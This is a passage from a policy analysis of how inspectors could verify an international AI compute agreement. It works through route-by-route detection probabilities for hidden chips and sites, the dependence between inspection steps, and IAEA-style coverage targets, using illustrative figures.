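Another approach is to estimate how much compute a State could hide in total. The AI Futures Project does this in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development and move their chips into data centres that both can inspect. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. Most chips are in huge data centres, and the two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But the summary also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which is a different claim. If China had a tenth of the world's chips (an invented share) and hid 1.5% of the world total, it would be hiding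 15% of its own.

The group's own modelling suggests that the hidden share is measured against the world total. The group modelled a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement and facing competent American countermeasures. Its 80% interval for what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, so a hidden share of 1.5% is just above the pessimistic end of the range.

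The median for the secret project is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects it. The scenario has around 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the median would be roughly 0.75% of the total. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project with about 500,000 H100e, which is still five times what the State in the worked example wants. These figures describe how much there might be to find, not the probability of detecting it.

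Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, give a similar figure of about 99%, but theirs is the share of AI compute in large data centres that States could declare. It doesn't measure how likely inspectors are to find the other 1%.

With public data alone, a much larger share could stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, or about 5% of the present total. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments can use company records, which should narrow the gap. Its estimate is still a judgement about a situation nobody has experienced. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, the team calls its model of secret projects a current best guess and says its members had different intuitions.

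Whether inspectors find a hidden project in time also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The main danger the plan addresses is a secret project that reaches an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade on the hidden compute. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding the project each year, they would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten years. But if the agreement prohibited any training run of $10^{27}$ operations, the same annual chance would give almost no protection, because 1.5 million H100e could finish such a run in about eight days at the speed assumed earlier.

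### Tracking chips or searching for sites

These estimates are weak, which supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for buildings. They calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, somewhat more than the 100 megawatts assumed for the example. That much power is hard to hide, but they note that some aircraft carrier reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a State might be able to generate it covertly. Sensors that detect underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other tunnels. Scher and Thiergart consider human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, feasible within a year, but these depend on people being willing to talk.

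Tracking, unlike searching, doesn't get harder as chips become more efficient. A chip with a serial number stays on the register whether its building draws 100 megawatts or 0.1. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working as agreements set lower limits on compute.

An Inspectorate would still have to search for chips that the register omits, but good records would make the search easier. If a chip balance showed that at most 20,000 H100e could be missing, inspectors would know that any hidden site drew no more than about 20 megawatts at the example's assumed rate. They could begin with the last recorded owners of the missing chips.

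## Combining the steps into a figure for each route

With an estimate for each step, the Inspectorate can calculate the coverage of a whole route. Detecting one step is enough, so the State escapes only if inspectors miss every step.

### Multiplying the chances of a miss

Number the steps from 1 to $n$, and let $M_k$ be the event that inspectors miss step $k$. The probability that they miss every step is

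$$P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_1, \dots, M_{n-1}).$$

This holds for any route, however its steps are related. Each factor is the chance that inspectors miss a step given that they missed all the earlier ones, and analysts who forget that condition can easily use the wrong number.

Suppose a State makes 100 attempts to buy chips and run them in secret. Inspectors notice the purchase in 40 of them and follow the chips to the site every time. In the other 60 they have no lead, but they still find the site in 30, so they detect 70 of the 100 attempts. The right detection probability for the site is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Combining it with 40% for the purchase gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%. If an analyst instead uses 70% for the site, because inspectors found 70 of the 100 sites, the result is 1 − 0.60 × 0.30 = 82%, which is too high.

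If missing one step doesn't change the chance of missing the next, the conditions drop out. (They don't if, say, one disguise protects both steps.) Writing $\beta_k$ for the non-detection probability at step $k$, the path coverage is then

$$C = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} \beta_k.$$

Listner and colleagues use this product rule, multiplying over the technical objectives at each step as well as over the steps. Two ways of detecting the same step therefore combine just as two steps do. If satellite images would reveal a site with probability 20% and informants would independently reveal it with probability 37.5%, inspectors would miss it with probability 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The rule favours the defender. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that the defender can keep adding layers of detection against an adversary who has to stay hidden.

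Combining scores instead of probabilities would hide the benefit of extra layers. Snell (2014), a Sandia National Laboratories presentation on guarding nuclear sites, describes a common shortcut that rates each step from very low to very high and gives the path the highest rating of any step. Six steps with a 35% chance of detection each would all rate "low", and so would the path, even though the product rule gives the path a 92% chance of detection.

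### The four routes in the example

The detection probabilities below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of what real inspectors could achieve. Suppose inspectors would detect misuse of a declared data centre with probability 80%, diversion with 70%, unreported purchase and import with 40%, unreported manufacture with 60%, and the running of an undeclared site with 50%. The figure for diversion is lower than random sampling would normally give for 100,000 missing H100e, because stand-ins might have replaced the missing chips on the racks.

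| Route | Chance that inspectors miss every step | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Misuse | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2. Diversion | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 85% |
| 3. Purchase | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 70% |
| 4. Manufacture | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 80% |

Diversion has higher coverage than misuse, even though misuse is the step that inspectors are most likely to detect. This is because a State that diverts chips has to avoid detection twice, rather than once as it would if it misused its own data centre.

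Purchase is the weakest path, so the Inspectorate can promise only 70% coverage. The average of about 79% would apply only if a State picked its route at random. Guards at nuclear sites use the same criterion. In Snell's account, the most vulnerable path is the one on which they are least likely to interrupt an intruder.

The criterion can overstate coverage when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the true detection probability for misuse is either 65% or 95%, with equal likelihood, and only the State knows which. Inspectors would report the average, 80%, and name purchase as the weakest path at 70%. But the State will choose misuse if the true figure is 65% and purchase if it is 95%, so the coverage of the weakest path averages 67.5%.

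If the State can combine any way of getting chips with any kind of site, analysts can find the weakest path without calculating every path. They take the lowest detection probability for getting chips and the lowest for a site, multiply the two chances of escaping detection, and subtract the result from 1. Snell uses this method for the layers of protection around a target. An intruder can cross the outer layer by a fence (35% detection) or a gate (50%), and the inner one by a duct (75%), a door (90%) or a wall (99%). The fence and the duct give 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, and every other combination gives a higher figure.

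### What better site detection would buy

Three of the four routes pass through the undeclared site, so a change in that one probability moves three figures at once:

| Site detection | Misuse | Diversion | Purchase | Manufacture | Weakest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 52% | 68% | Purchase |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 70% | 80% | Purchase |
| 75% | 80% | 92.5% | 85% | 90% | Misuse |

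Raising site detection from 50% to 75% lifts the weakest figure from 70% to 80%. The weakest figure reaches 80% when site detection reaches 67%, at which point purchase is as likely to be detected as misuse. Raising site detection further improves detection only on routes that the State already had reason to avoid. Beyond that point, only better monitoring of declared data centres would raise the weakest figure.

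The 20% row may be closer to what inspectors would face, since Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that a carefully concealed site of this size would be found. In that case, detection would be far weaker on the purchase route than on the misuse route, and the money would be better spent on searching for sites or on the supply channels.

### Working backwards from a target

The parties might instead agree on a coverage target $C$ and ask how good detection has to be at each step. If a route has $n$ independent steps and inspectors are equally likely to detect each one, they need

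$$p = 1 - (1 - C)^{1/n}.$$

For 90% coverage, a route with a single step needs a 90% chance of detection at that step, while two steps need 68% each, three need 54% each and four need 44% each. Moderate detection at several steps can therefore give the same coverage as excellent detection at one. But a purchase counts as several steps only if inspectors have a separate chance of noticing each one, such as the order, the shipment and the arrival at customs. Relabelling a single activity as three doesn't lower the requirement.

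In the example, the steps have unequal detection probabilities. If site detection stays at 50%, inspectors need an 80% chance of detecting each of diversion, purchase and manufacture to reach 90% coverage on those three routes, because the chance of missing both steps on a route is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Purchase detection would have to double from 40%. If the State conceals its site so well that inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding it, purchase detection has to reach 87.5%. If purchase detection stays at 40% instead, site detection has to reach 83%. The misuse route has only one detection step, so detection there has to reach 90%.

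An 80% chance of detecting purchases would be ambitious. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate for chip smuggling was only about 25%.

### A State that splits its acquisition

The State could divert 50,000 H100e, buy another 50,000 and run them all at one undeclared site. Analysts have to add this plan to the four routes by hand.

It is tempting to multiply the chances of a miss for the two routes, 0.15 and 0.30, which gives a coverage of 95.5%. That counts the site twice. There is one building to find, and inspectors either find it or they don't. Counting it once gives

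$$C = 1 - 0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.91.$$

Even 91% is too high, because the 70% for diversion and the 40% for purchase each apply to a State that gets all 100,000 H100e by that route alone. Smaller amounts are harder to notice, and how much harder depends on the kind of check.

In random sampling, halving the number of missing chips turns the chance of a miss into its square root. If both steps follow this rule, inspectors miss the diversion with probability $\sqrt{0.30}$, or 0.55, and the purchase with probability $\sqrt{0.60}$, or 0.77. Coverage of the split plan is then about 79%, between the 70% for buying everything and the 85% for diverting everything. Coverage of any other split also falls between those two figures, so under this rule the State would do better to buy all its chips.

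Checks with an alarm level behave differently. In the chip balance with a standard error of 50,000 H100e, halving the diversion from 100,000 to 50,000 cut the detection probability from 64% to 26%. The square-root rule would have left it at 40%. Suppose that halving the amounts reduces detection of the diversion to 25% and of the purchase to 10% (invented figures). Then

$$C = 1 - 0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 \approx 0.66,$$

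which is lower than for any of the four original routes. The split becomes the weakest path whenever the chance of missing both the smaller diversion and the smaller purchase exceeds 0.60, the chance of missing the full purchase.

### Counting only detection that comes in time

All these figures assume that inspectors detect a step early enough to act on it. People who guard nuclear sites don't make that assumption. They count an alarm only if the response force can arrive before the intruders finish.

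Snell works through an attack on a pump in which the response force needs 120 seconds:

| Intruders' task | Chance of detection | Seconds left when detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climb the fence | 10% | 257 |
| Run across the outer area | 10% | 250 |
| Blow open a door | 60% | 205 |
| Run through the building | 10% | 165 |
| Cut through an inner barrier | 70% | 105 |
| Cross the vital area | 0% | 50 |
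| Sabotage the pump | 100% | 50 |

The last useful chance to detect the intruders comes as they run through the building. The probability that the guards miss them at every step up to that point is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.29, so the guards have a 71% chance of interrupting the attack. Including the inner barrier would raise the figure to 91%, but an alarm there comes 15 seconds too late. Including every task would raise it to 100%, because somebody is certain to notice the sabotage itself. An AI path has a similar last step if the State eventually announces the model it has trained. Everyone then detects the violation, so multiplying the miss probabilities across all the steps would wrongly imply perfect coverage.

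Few deadlines are as sharp as this one. Snell also gives a version that weights each chance of detection by the probability that the response will succeed. For AI compute, let $p_j$ be the probability of detecting step $j$ given that inspectors missed the earlier steps, and $r_j$ the probability that the parties can still stop the violation if they learn of it then. Timely coverage is

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\, r_j \prod_{k<j} (1 - p_k).$$

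In Snell's five-step example, the guards have a 94% chance of noticing the intruders at some point but only a 56% chance of defeating them. The purchase route shows a similar drop. Suppose the parties could stop the State with probability 0.9 if inspectors detect the purchase, because the chips still have to be installed. If inspectors detect only the site, the probability falls to 0.4, since the prohibited run may be nearly over. Timely coverage is then 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.4, or 48%, compared with 70% when timing is ignored.

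Building up a hidden stock of chips takes months, which makes it more like theft by an employee than an armed raid. Durán and Wyss, in *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*, model such a theft as a race against routine inventory checks. In one of their cases, staff check the material daily with a 2% chance of noticing that some is missing, and the thief is equally likely to remove the material on any of 30 days. If the checks are independent, 30 of them would have a 45% chance of catching the problem. But only checks made before the material leaves are in time, and they have about a 26% chance of catching it. Inspectors have more time to catch diverted chips, because if they find a gap in the register they can still act until the prohibited run is finished.

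### Turning an annual rate into a figure for the route

Inspectors will often express detection as a probability per year, while a route takes as long as it takes. If the chance of detection is steady over time and equals $P$ in one year, then over $t$ years it is

$$1 - (1 - P)^t.$$

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance per year of finding the State's undeclared site. With 100,000 H100e, a run of $10^{27}$ operations takes about 117 days, or 0.32 years. The chance of finding the site in that time is $1 - 0.5^{0.32}$, or 20%. Over one year it is 50%, and over two years 75%. These are the three rows in the table of site detection above, so the coverage of the purchase route could be 52%, 70% or 85% with the same inspectors, depending on the length of time counted.

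The length of time to use depends on when the site becomes visible and when discovery stops being useful. If the run ends after 117 days and nothing revealed the site before it started, the right entry is 20%, not the 75% an analyst might enter because the State keeps the building open for two years. Discovery in the other 20 months would come too late. If construction took eight months and was just as noticeable, inspectors would have about a year before the run ended, which gives 50%. If governments needed the last three months of that year to confirm the finding and shut the site down, only nine months would count. Site detection would then be 41%, and the purchase route would have a coverage of 64%.

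An annual audit for misuse, like a yearly chip balance, could come months after the run had ended. Continuous monitoring avoids this delay. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter detected most disguised training runs within a day, though runs using the best disguise, which needed 93% more compute, escaped detection about one time in seven.

A published figure can also combine the chance of detection with the chance that the violation achieves its aim. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough. Coverage could still be lower than 90%. If the project had a 30% chance of escaping detection and, having escaped, a 30% chance of progressing fast enough, it would succeed 9% of the time, but coverage would be only 70%.

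## Testing whether the steps are independent

The 70% coverage of the purchase route comes from multiplying two chances of a miss, 0.60 for the purchase and 0.50 for the site. That is correct only if the two steps are independent. Independence means that, given that the State takes this path, missing one step tells analysts nothing about whether inspectors will miss the next:

$$P(M_2 \mid M_1) = P(M_2).$$

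In the example, independence would require inspectors to find the site in half of the cases where they had missed the purchase. This is a strong assumption, because in those cases the State has already hidden an order for 100,000 H100e. Listner and colleagues state the same assumption when they combine errors from the stages of intelligence work, and multiplying probabilities along a path also requires it.

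Detection steps aren't independent if the same thing can defeat more than one of them, even when different teams carry them out with different instruments and never speak to each other.

### Why inspectors miss several steps together

There are at least four reasons to expect this on a path to hidden compute:

- One concealment effort can protect every step. A security service that sets up a convincing front company can probably also vet the staff of the secret site.
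- Several checks can rely on the same State records or the same informants. If the State supplies both the customs records and the electricity records, it can falsify both. If it arrests an informant who knew about the purchase and the site, inspectors lose two chances at once.
- Inspectors can share a false assumption. If they all believe that the State can only use one company's chips, they may watch the wrong dealers and also look for a building with the wrong power draw.
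- The State can adapt to what inspectors watch. It might make a small purchase first and build the site only if nobody reacts. The sites that inspectors then have to find belong mostly to States that are good at hiding purchases.

Durán and Wyss's model of nuclear theft illustrates how much a shared source can matter. It includes four recurring checks, two of which the same worker performs every day. If somebody else is the thief, the probability of losing the material is 0.9%. If that worker is the thief and falsifies both results, the probability rises to 14.5%. Giving one of the two checks to another person brings it back to 0.9%, even though the thief still performs the other.

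Honest people make dependent mistakes too. Durán and Wyss use a formula from a handbook on human error in nuclear power plants. If someone misses a problem with probability $\beta$ on an independent check, the chance of missing it again just after a miss is

$$\frac{1 + a\beta}{1 + a},$$

where a smaller $a$ means stronger dependence. At the level that the handbook calls high dependence, $a$ is 1. A checker who misses 10% of problems at first then misses 55% of the remaining ones on the second look, 78% on the third and 89% on the fourth. Four looks together miss 3.8% of problems, compared with 0.01% if they were independent.

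### How much dependence lowers coverage

The correlation between two misses, $\rho$, is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to happen together. The chance of missing both steps is

$$P(M_1 \cap M_2) = \beta_1\beta_2 + \rho\sqrt{\beta_1(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_2(1-\beta_2)}.$$

For the purchase route with a correlation of 0.5, this is

$$0.30 + 0.5\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.50} \approx 0.42,$$

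so coverage falls from 70% to 58%. When inspectors had missed the purchase, they would find only about 30% of the sites.

No inspection records exist from which to estimate $\rho$, but analysts can set limits on coverage without assuming anything about it. Suppose the State makes 100 attempts, and inspectors miss the purchase in 60 of them and the site in 50. They can't miss both more often than they miss the site, so at most 50 attempts escape detection and coverage is at least 50%. The misses add up to 110, so inspectors must miss both the purchase and the site in at least 10 of the 100 attempts, and coverage is at most 90%.

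The same reasoning works for any number of steps. If $p_k$ is the detection probability at step $k$,

$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; C \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k p_k\Big).$$

The lower limit is the detection probability of the best single step, because in the worst case the other steps add nothing. Here is what that means for the four routes:

| Route | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
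| Misuse | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Diversion | 85% | 74% | 70% |
| Purchase | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| Manufacture | 80% | 68% | 60% |

Purchase has the lowest coverage in every column. But diversion has higher coverage than misuse only if the two steps of diversion are close to independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the second chance of detection no longer makes up for the lower detection probability at the first step.

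### Good and poor concealment

Experts may find it hard to judge a correlation, because it doesn't describe anything they can observe. They may find it easier to say how detection would change if the State were good or bad at hiding things. Suppose that the two cases are equally likely:

| Concealment | Purchase detected | Site detected | Inspectors miss both | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
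| Good | 10% | 20% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 28% |
| Poor | 70% | 80% | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 94% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 0.39 | 61% |

The average detection probabilities are still 40% and 50%, but coverage is 61% instead of 70%. This is a common-cause model, because one cause, the quality of the concealment, affects both steps.

The steps are independent within each case but dependent overall, because inspectors don't know which case they are in. If they miss the purchase, the probability that concealment is good rises from 50% to 75%, and their chance of finding the site falls from 50% to 35%.

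The 61% is an average over what inspectors don't know. If the State can choose how well to hide, it will choose good concealment, and coverage will be 28%. This is below the 50% limit calculated above because that limit assumed detection probabilities of 40% and 50%, and good concealment lowers both.

The model also helps estimate how much an extra check would add. Suppose a third check would detect half of all attempts on average. If it detects 90% of the poorly hidden attempts but only 10% of the well-hidden ones, it raises coverage from 61% to about 67%. If it detects half of each group, it raises coverage to about 80%. Multiplying the checks' average miss rates would imply 85% coverage in both cases.

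### Separate targets and one detector

Misses can be dependent even if the State makes no common effort to hide anything. Frosch's *A Spatial Configuration Effect on the Probability of Detection* demonstrates this with a game inspired by naval minefields. A player puts a detector at random in one of six boxes in a row and leaves it there. Targets then arrive one at a time, each going at random into one of the four middle boxes. The detector notices a target in its own box or in the box next to it.

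The targets are placed independently, and each has a 1/2 chance of detection. If the detections were also independent, two targets would both escape with probability 1/4, or 6/24. The actual probability is 7/24. If the first target escapes, the detector is probably near one end of the row, where it covers fewer of the middle boxes, so the second target's chance of escaping rises from 1/2 to 7/12.

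The error grows quickly with the number of targets. With 20 targets, all of them escape about once in 950 games, more than 1,100 times as often as the roughly once in a million that independence implies. Frosch also gives a version with a longer-range detector that can be further from the targets. Each target still has a 1/2 chance of detection, but all 20 escape in about 36% of games, because the detector often can't reach any of the boxes they use.

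The same thing could happen with the 100 small sites considered earlier, even if no single disguise protects them all. If the analysts' image classifier doesn't recognise the kind of building the State uses, it will miss every site, whether or not the State knows about the gap.

Detections are independent in some versions of the game. In one, the detector covers the same number of target boxes wherever it is, so missing one target reveals nothing useful about the detector's position. Frosch points out that the usual calculation would also be right if someone moved the detector at random before each target arrived. Inspectors could similarly change at random which dealers they audit and which regions they search. A gap that protected one purchase would then be less likely to protect the next.

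### When one step helps inspectors find another

Dependence can also help the inspectors, because avoiding one check may expose a State more to another. Baker and colleagues mention a State that hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. The State might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and the company's staff could then report the data centre.

Inspectors may also use a weak sign at one step to decide where to look at the next. Baker and colleagues suggest following up ambiguous findings with a focused investigation, such as more interviews or larger samples. Durán and Wyss model this effect by changing the detection probability of later checks once staff are looking for missing material.

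Suppose again that the State makes 100 attempts on the purchase route and inspectors detect 40 of the purchases. In 30 of the other 60 attempts, they notice an odd payment. It isn't enough to count as a detection, but it tells them which region to search. If this raises their chance of finding the site from 50% to 80%, the number of attempts they miss altogether is

$$30 \times 0.20 + 30 \times 0.50 = 21,$$

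and coverage is 79% instead of 70%.

This works only if the people who see the payment tell the people who search for sites, and if not too many innocent payments look just as odd. If inspectors had a thousand such payments to follow up each year, they might search no better than before.

### Are the proposed verification layers independent?

Baker and colleagues claim that States could eventually use "six largely independent verification approaches with substantial redundancy". The six are security features on chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues call each a layer, meaning a set of similar mechanisms that together cover every verification task, from checking declared work to finding hidden clusters.

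They make this claim partly because a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, and each layer has its own assumptions and weaknesses. For example, the first layer depends on secure AI chips, while taps and sensors are separate devices whose designs both sides could inspect. The layers that rely on people instead assume that a large group can't easily keep a secret. Staff might also report an attempt to defeat the technical layers, because the State would need people to design hardware flaws or tamper with equipment.

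This last reason supports having several layers, but it isn't a reason to think that they are independent. It is a helpful form of dependence, like the underwater data centre. The details that Baker and colleagues give also reveal several things that the layers have in common:

| Mechanisms | What they share | What could defeat them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and servers that refuse prohibited work, and tracking chips from the factory | Someone has to find the chips before fitting or tracking them | Older chips that nobody found when the agreement began |
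| Network taps and sensors | Secure computers to analyse the data, and the State's declarations to compare it with | A flaw in those computers |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources | People who know about the violation | A small, loyal and closely watched staff |

The first row matters most for the purchase route. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips built to block prohibited work are only partly redundant with the other ways of finding hidden clusters. Before those chips can help, inspectors have to locate chip plants and perhaps older clusters, probably using people and satellite images.

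Automation could weaken all three layers in the last row at once. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, but Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems may reduce the number of people a project needs. National intelligence depends least on these people, since agencies can also intercept communications or break into computers.

Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site (an invented figure). Six independent layers would detect it with probability $1-0.5^6$, or 98%. If the three technical layers always failed together, and the three that rely on people did too, there would in effect be only two layers, and the probability would fall to 75%. The real layers are probably somewhere between these two cases. The claim by Baker and colleagues that the layers are "largely independent" is reasonable if it means that they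 have different main weaknesses, but it doesn't justify multiplying the six layers' chances of missing a site.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make a similar argument without claiming independence. They list ten methods and say that no single one is foolproof, so they match each method's limitations with other methods that could compensate. They call the combination a "Swiss cheese" model, in which the strengths of some methods cover the holes in others.

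Some of these pairs are convincing. A State that makes its own chips leaves no trace in customs data, but inspectors at its chip plants might notice the production. In other pairs, the same tactic could defeat both methods. Wasil and colleagues suggest location tracking as a complement to customs data, but they also say that a State could evade customs checks by using older chips, and that location tracking would cover only new ones. A State with enough old chips would therefore evade both. Wasil and colleagues also pair satellite images with energy monitoring, but a data centre disguised as part of a power plant might escape both.

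The three kinds of inspection (of data centres, chip plants and AI developers) all need the State's permission, so a State could block all three by refusing entry, although the refusal would itself be suspicious.

Two methods are also not independent when one only confirms what the other has found. Wasil and colleagues propose that a whistleblower's report could trigger an inspection. Suppose a violation has a 20% chance of being reported, and an inspection would confirm a true report with probability 90%. If inspectors visit only after a report, they detect the violation with probability 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%. An analyst who treated the report and the inspection as independent layers would get 1 − 0.80 × 0.10, or 92%.

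### A procedure for the Inspectorate

Analysts can test the assumption of independence in four steps.

1. **List what each pair of steps shares.** This includes records, informants, equipment, assumptions, and any State organisation that could hide both steps. Earlier, the 50% for the undeclared site combined satellite images (20%) with informants (37.5%). Suppose the 40% for the purchase likewise combines dealers' sales records (20%) with informants (25%). The two steps then share their informants.

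2. **Merge checks that would fail together.** If the same people would report the purchase and the site, analysts should count them once and keep the higher figure. Inspectors then miss everything with probability 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.40, so coverage is 60% instead of 70%.

3. **Test the whole path with exercises.** Separate tests of purchases and sites could confirm the 40% and the 50%, but would reveal nothing about whether the misses come together. One team should therefore attempt the whole path, using the same concealment throughout. Wasil and colleagues suggest alternating rounds, in which one team plans a violation, another works out how to catch it, and the first then looks for a way around. The site searchers should do some exercises without hearing about the purchase, which would reveal shared weaknesses, and others with the normal exchange of information, which would measure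 how much leads help.

4. **Report a range.** Exercises alone are unlikely to settle the question. As with the staged purchases described earlier, 12 detections in 20 exercises would leave a range from about 36% to 81%, which includes both the 70% for independent steps and the 58% for a correlation of 0.5. Telling those two apart reliably would take more than 100 exercises. For the purchase route, the Inspectorate could report 60–70%, name the shared informants as the reason for the range, and add that coverage could be as low as 50% even if both step estimates are right. It should report the 28% for good concealment separately, since that is the figure for a State that hides both steps well.

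## Setting coverage targets and dividing inspection effort

An Inspectorate that reports 60–70% coverage of the purchase route still has to decide whether that is enough and where extra inspectors would help most. The IAEA starts with a goal for how well inspections should cover each acquisition path. From that goal it derives a performance target for each technical objective, meaning how well inspectors must be able to detect a particular step. These targets then determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors act.

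### From coverage goals to inspection schedules

The IAEA's Pathfinder software supports each of these stages. According to Vincze and colleagues, the team that evaluates a State uses it to analyse the acquisition paths, apply the agency's coverage goals in a standard way, and assign performance targets that meet those goals. Pathfinder then gives the team the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection activities for each target. The abstract of their paper gives no values for the goals and doesn't indicate whether they are probabilities, so an Inspectorate for AI compute couldn't borrow a figure from it.

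The agency's older rules do contain numbers. Since the late 1980s its inspectors have followed the Safeguards Criteria, which specify what to do at each type of declared facility. According to the IAEA (2014), the Criteria use three detection probabilities: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). They also set time limits for detecting a sudden diversion. The limit is one month for unirradiated material that a State could put into a weapon most directly, three months if that material is irradiated, and a year for material that needs more processing.

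The table below applies the same three levels to a register of AI chips. The middle column gives the number of random checks needed if 1% of the chips are missing. The last column gives the coverage of a diversion route if inspectors also have an independent 50% chance of finding the undeclared site.

| Target for detecting diversion | Random checks | Coverage of the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, 20% | 23 | 60% |
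| Medium, 50% | 69 | 75% |
| High, 90% | 230 | 95% |

If the coverage goal were 75%, a medium target would be enough, and raising the target to high would more than triple the number of checks.

The intensity of an inspection is the number of checks it includes. How often inspections are needed depends on how fast the State could finish a run. In the worked example, a run of $10^{27}$ operations takes 117 days. If governments need 30 days to respond before the run finishes, and the State diverts its chips the day after an inspection, the next inspection has to come within 87 days. Inspectors would therefore have to visit at least five times a year.

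Safeguards experts Bytchkov and Cooley describe the whole planning process in *IAEA Safeguards System*, written for a Russian–American dialogue. They note that not every step or path needs the same effort. The IAEA gives an objective higher priority if the State has the technical ability to take the path, if the step involves material close to weapons use, if inspectors can address the step effectively, and if the objective covers several paths. Where possible, it also identifies more than one way to meet each objective so that it can compare their costs.

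An objective that covers several paths isn't always the best buy. Suppose that the parties want 85% coverage of every route in the example, where misuse and manufacture now have 80%, diversion 85% and purchase 70%. These are the available improvements, with invented costs:

| Improvement in detection | Annual cost | Coverage afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared site, from 50% to 75% | $20 million | Diversion 92.5%, purchase 85%, manufacture 90% |
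| Unreported purchase, from 40% to 70% | $12 million | Purchase 85% |
| Unreported manufacture, from 60% to 70% | $5 million | Manufacture 85% |
| Misuse, from 80% to 85% | $10 million | Misuse 85% |

The Inspectorate has to pay for the improvement in misuse detection either way. For the other routes, improving detection of purchase and manufacture separately costs $17 million, which is $3 million less than improving the search for sites. But a better search would also raise coverage of a route that analysts had left off the list, such as chips that the State never registered, from 50% to 75%. That may well be worth the extra $3 million.

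### What a target should measure

Safeguards experts disagree about whether a performance target must measure the chance of detection or can simply specify an amount of work. In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* (2019), the American officials Goodman, Adams and Lockwood call for "genuine metrics of safeguards effectiveness". They argue that the IAEA needs such targets to plan inspections and to check afterwards whether the inspections worked.

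For undeclared facilities, the agency appears to have chosen more modest targets. In *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, Arno (2022) infers from IAEA presentations that these targets would specify how often analysts do particular studies at headquarters and, where possible, how often inspectors visit. Arno uses fictional States to illustrate how the agency might choose the frequency, depth and focus of this work.

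A target for how often analysts review a region is easy to verify, but they can meet it without being likely to find anything. Suppose the target is to review satellite images of the region every month, and each review has a 5% chance of revealing a secret AI site. Twelve monthly reviews have a 46% chance of finding the site if they are independent, but only a 5% chance if they all succeed or fail together.

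The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria listed activities without the objectives behind them, and the agency found that its staff concentrated on completing the activities. Its current approach is supposed to correct that, so returning to activity counts for undeclared sites would be a step backwards. However, none of the four ways of estimating detection at undeclared sites gives a figure that anyone can check. Using the frequency of activities may therefore be better than inventing a probability, provided that nobody multiplies the frequencies along a path as if they were detection probabilities.

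The IAEA regards the problem as unfinished. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) lists 15 top-priority capabilities for which its safeguards department wants outside support. One is the ability to derive inspection frequencies and intensities from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities.

In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Jill Cooley and Bruce Moran conclude that general characteristics of a State, such as how well it cooperates, "cannot be meaningfully quantified". They don't say this of detection probabilities, and they expect the agency to set performance targets. They also accept indicators for particular practices, such as whether a State lets inspectors travel to a facility without delay.

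They oppose adding such ratings up into one score for the whole State. The items differ in importance, and the weights would reflect culture and politics. The score would also be no use to a planner, who couldn't tell from a low one whether the problem was late reports, missing visas or poor measurements. An Inspectorate for AI compute would do well to follow this advice. It can count the days that a State delayed a visit and recalculate the detection probability for that visit, without grading the State's good faith.

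### Equal targets and unequal effort

Much of this dispute stems from a concern about discrimination. If the agency designs a separate plan for each State, a State that receives more inspections may suspect political motives. Bytchkov and Cooley report that the analysis depends on each evaluation team's judgement of a State's technical capabilities, and that objectives customised for each State may lack objectivity and transparency. The plans are internal documents that even the State concerned can't see, and when Bytchkov and Cooley wrote, nobody had independently assessed how well the plans worked.

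*Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), which proposed an earlier software tool, argued that a standardised and reproducible analysis would help the agency treat States consistently. Goodman and colleagues expect well-defined targets to help in the same way.

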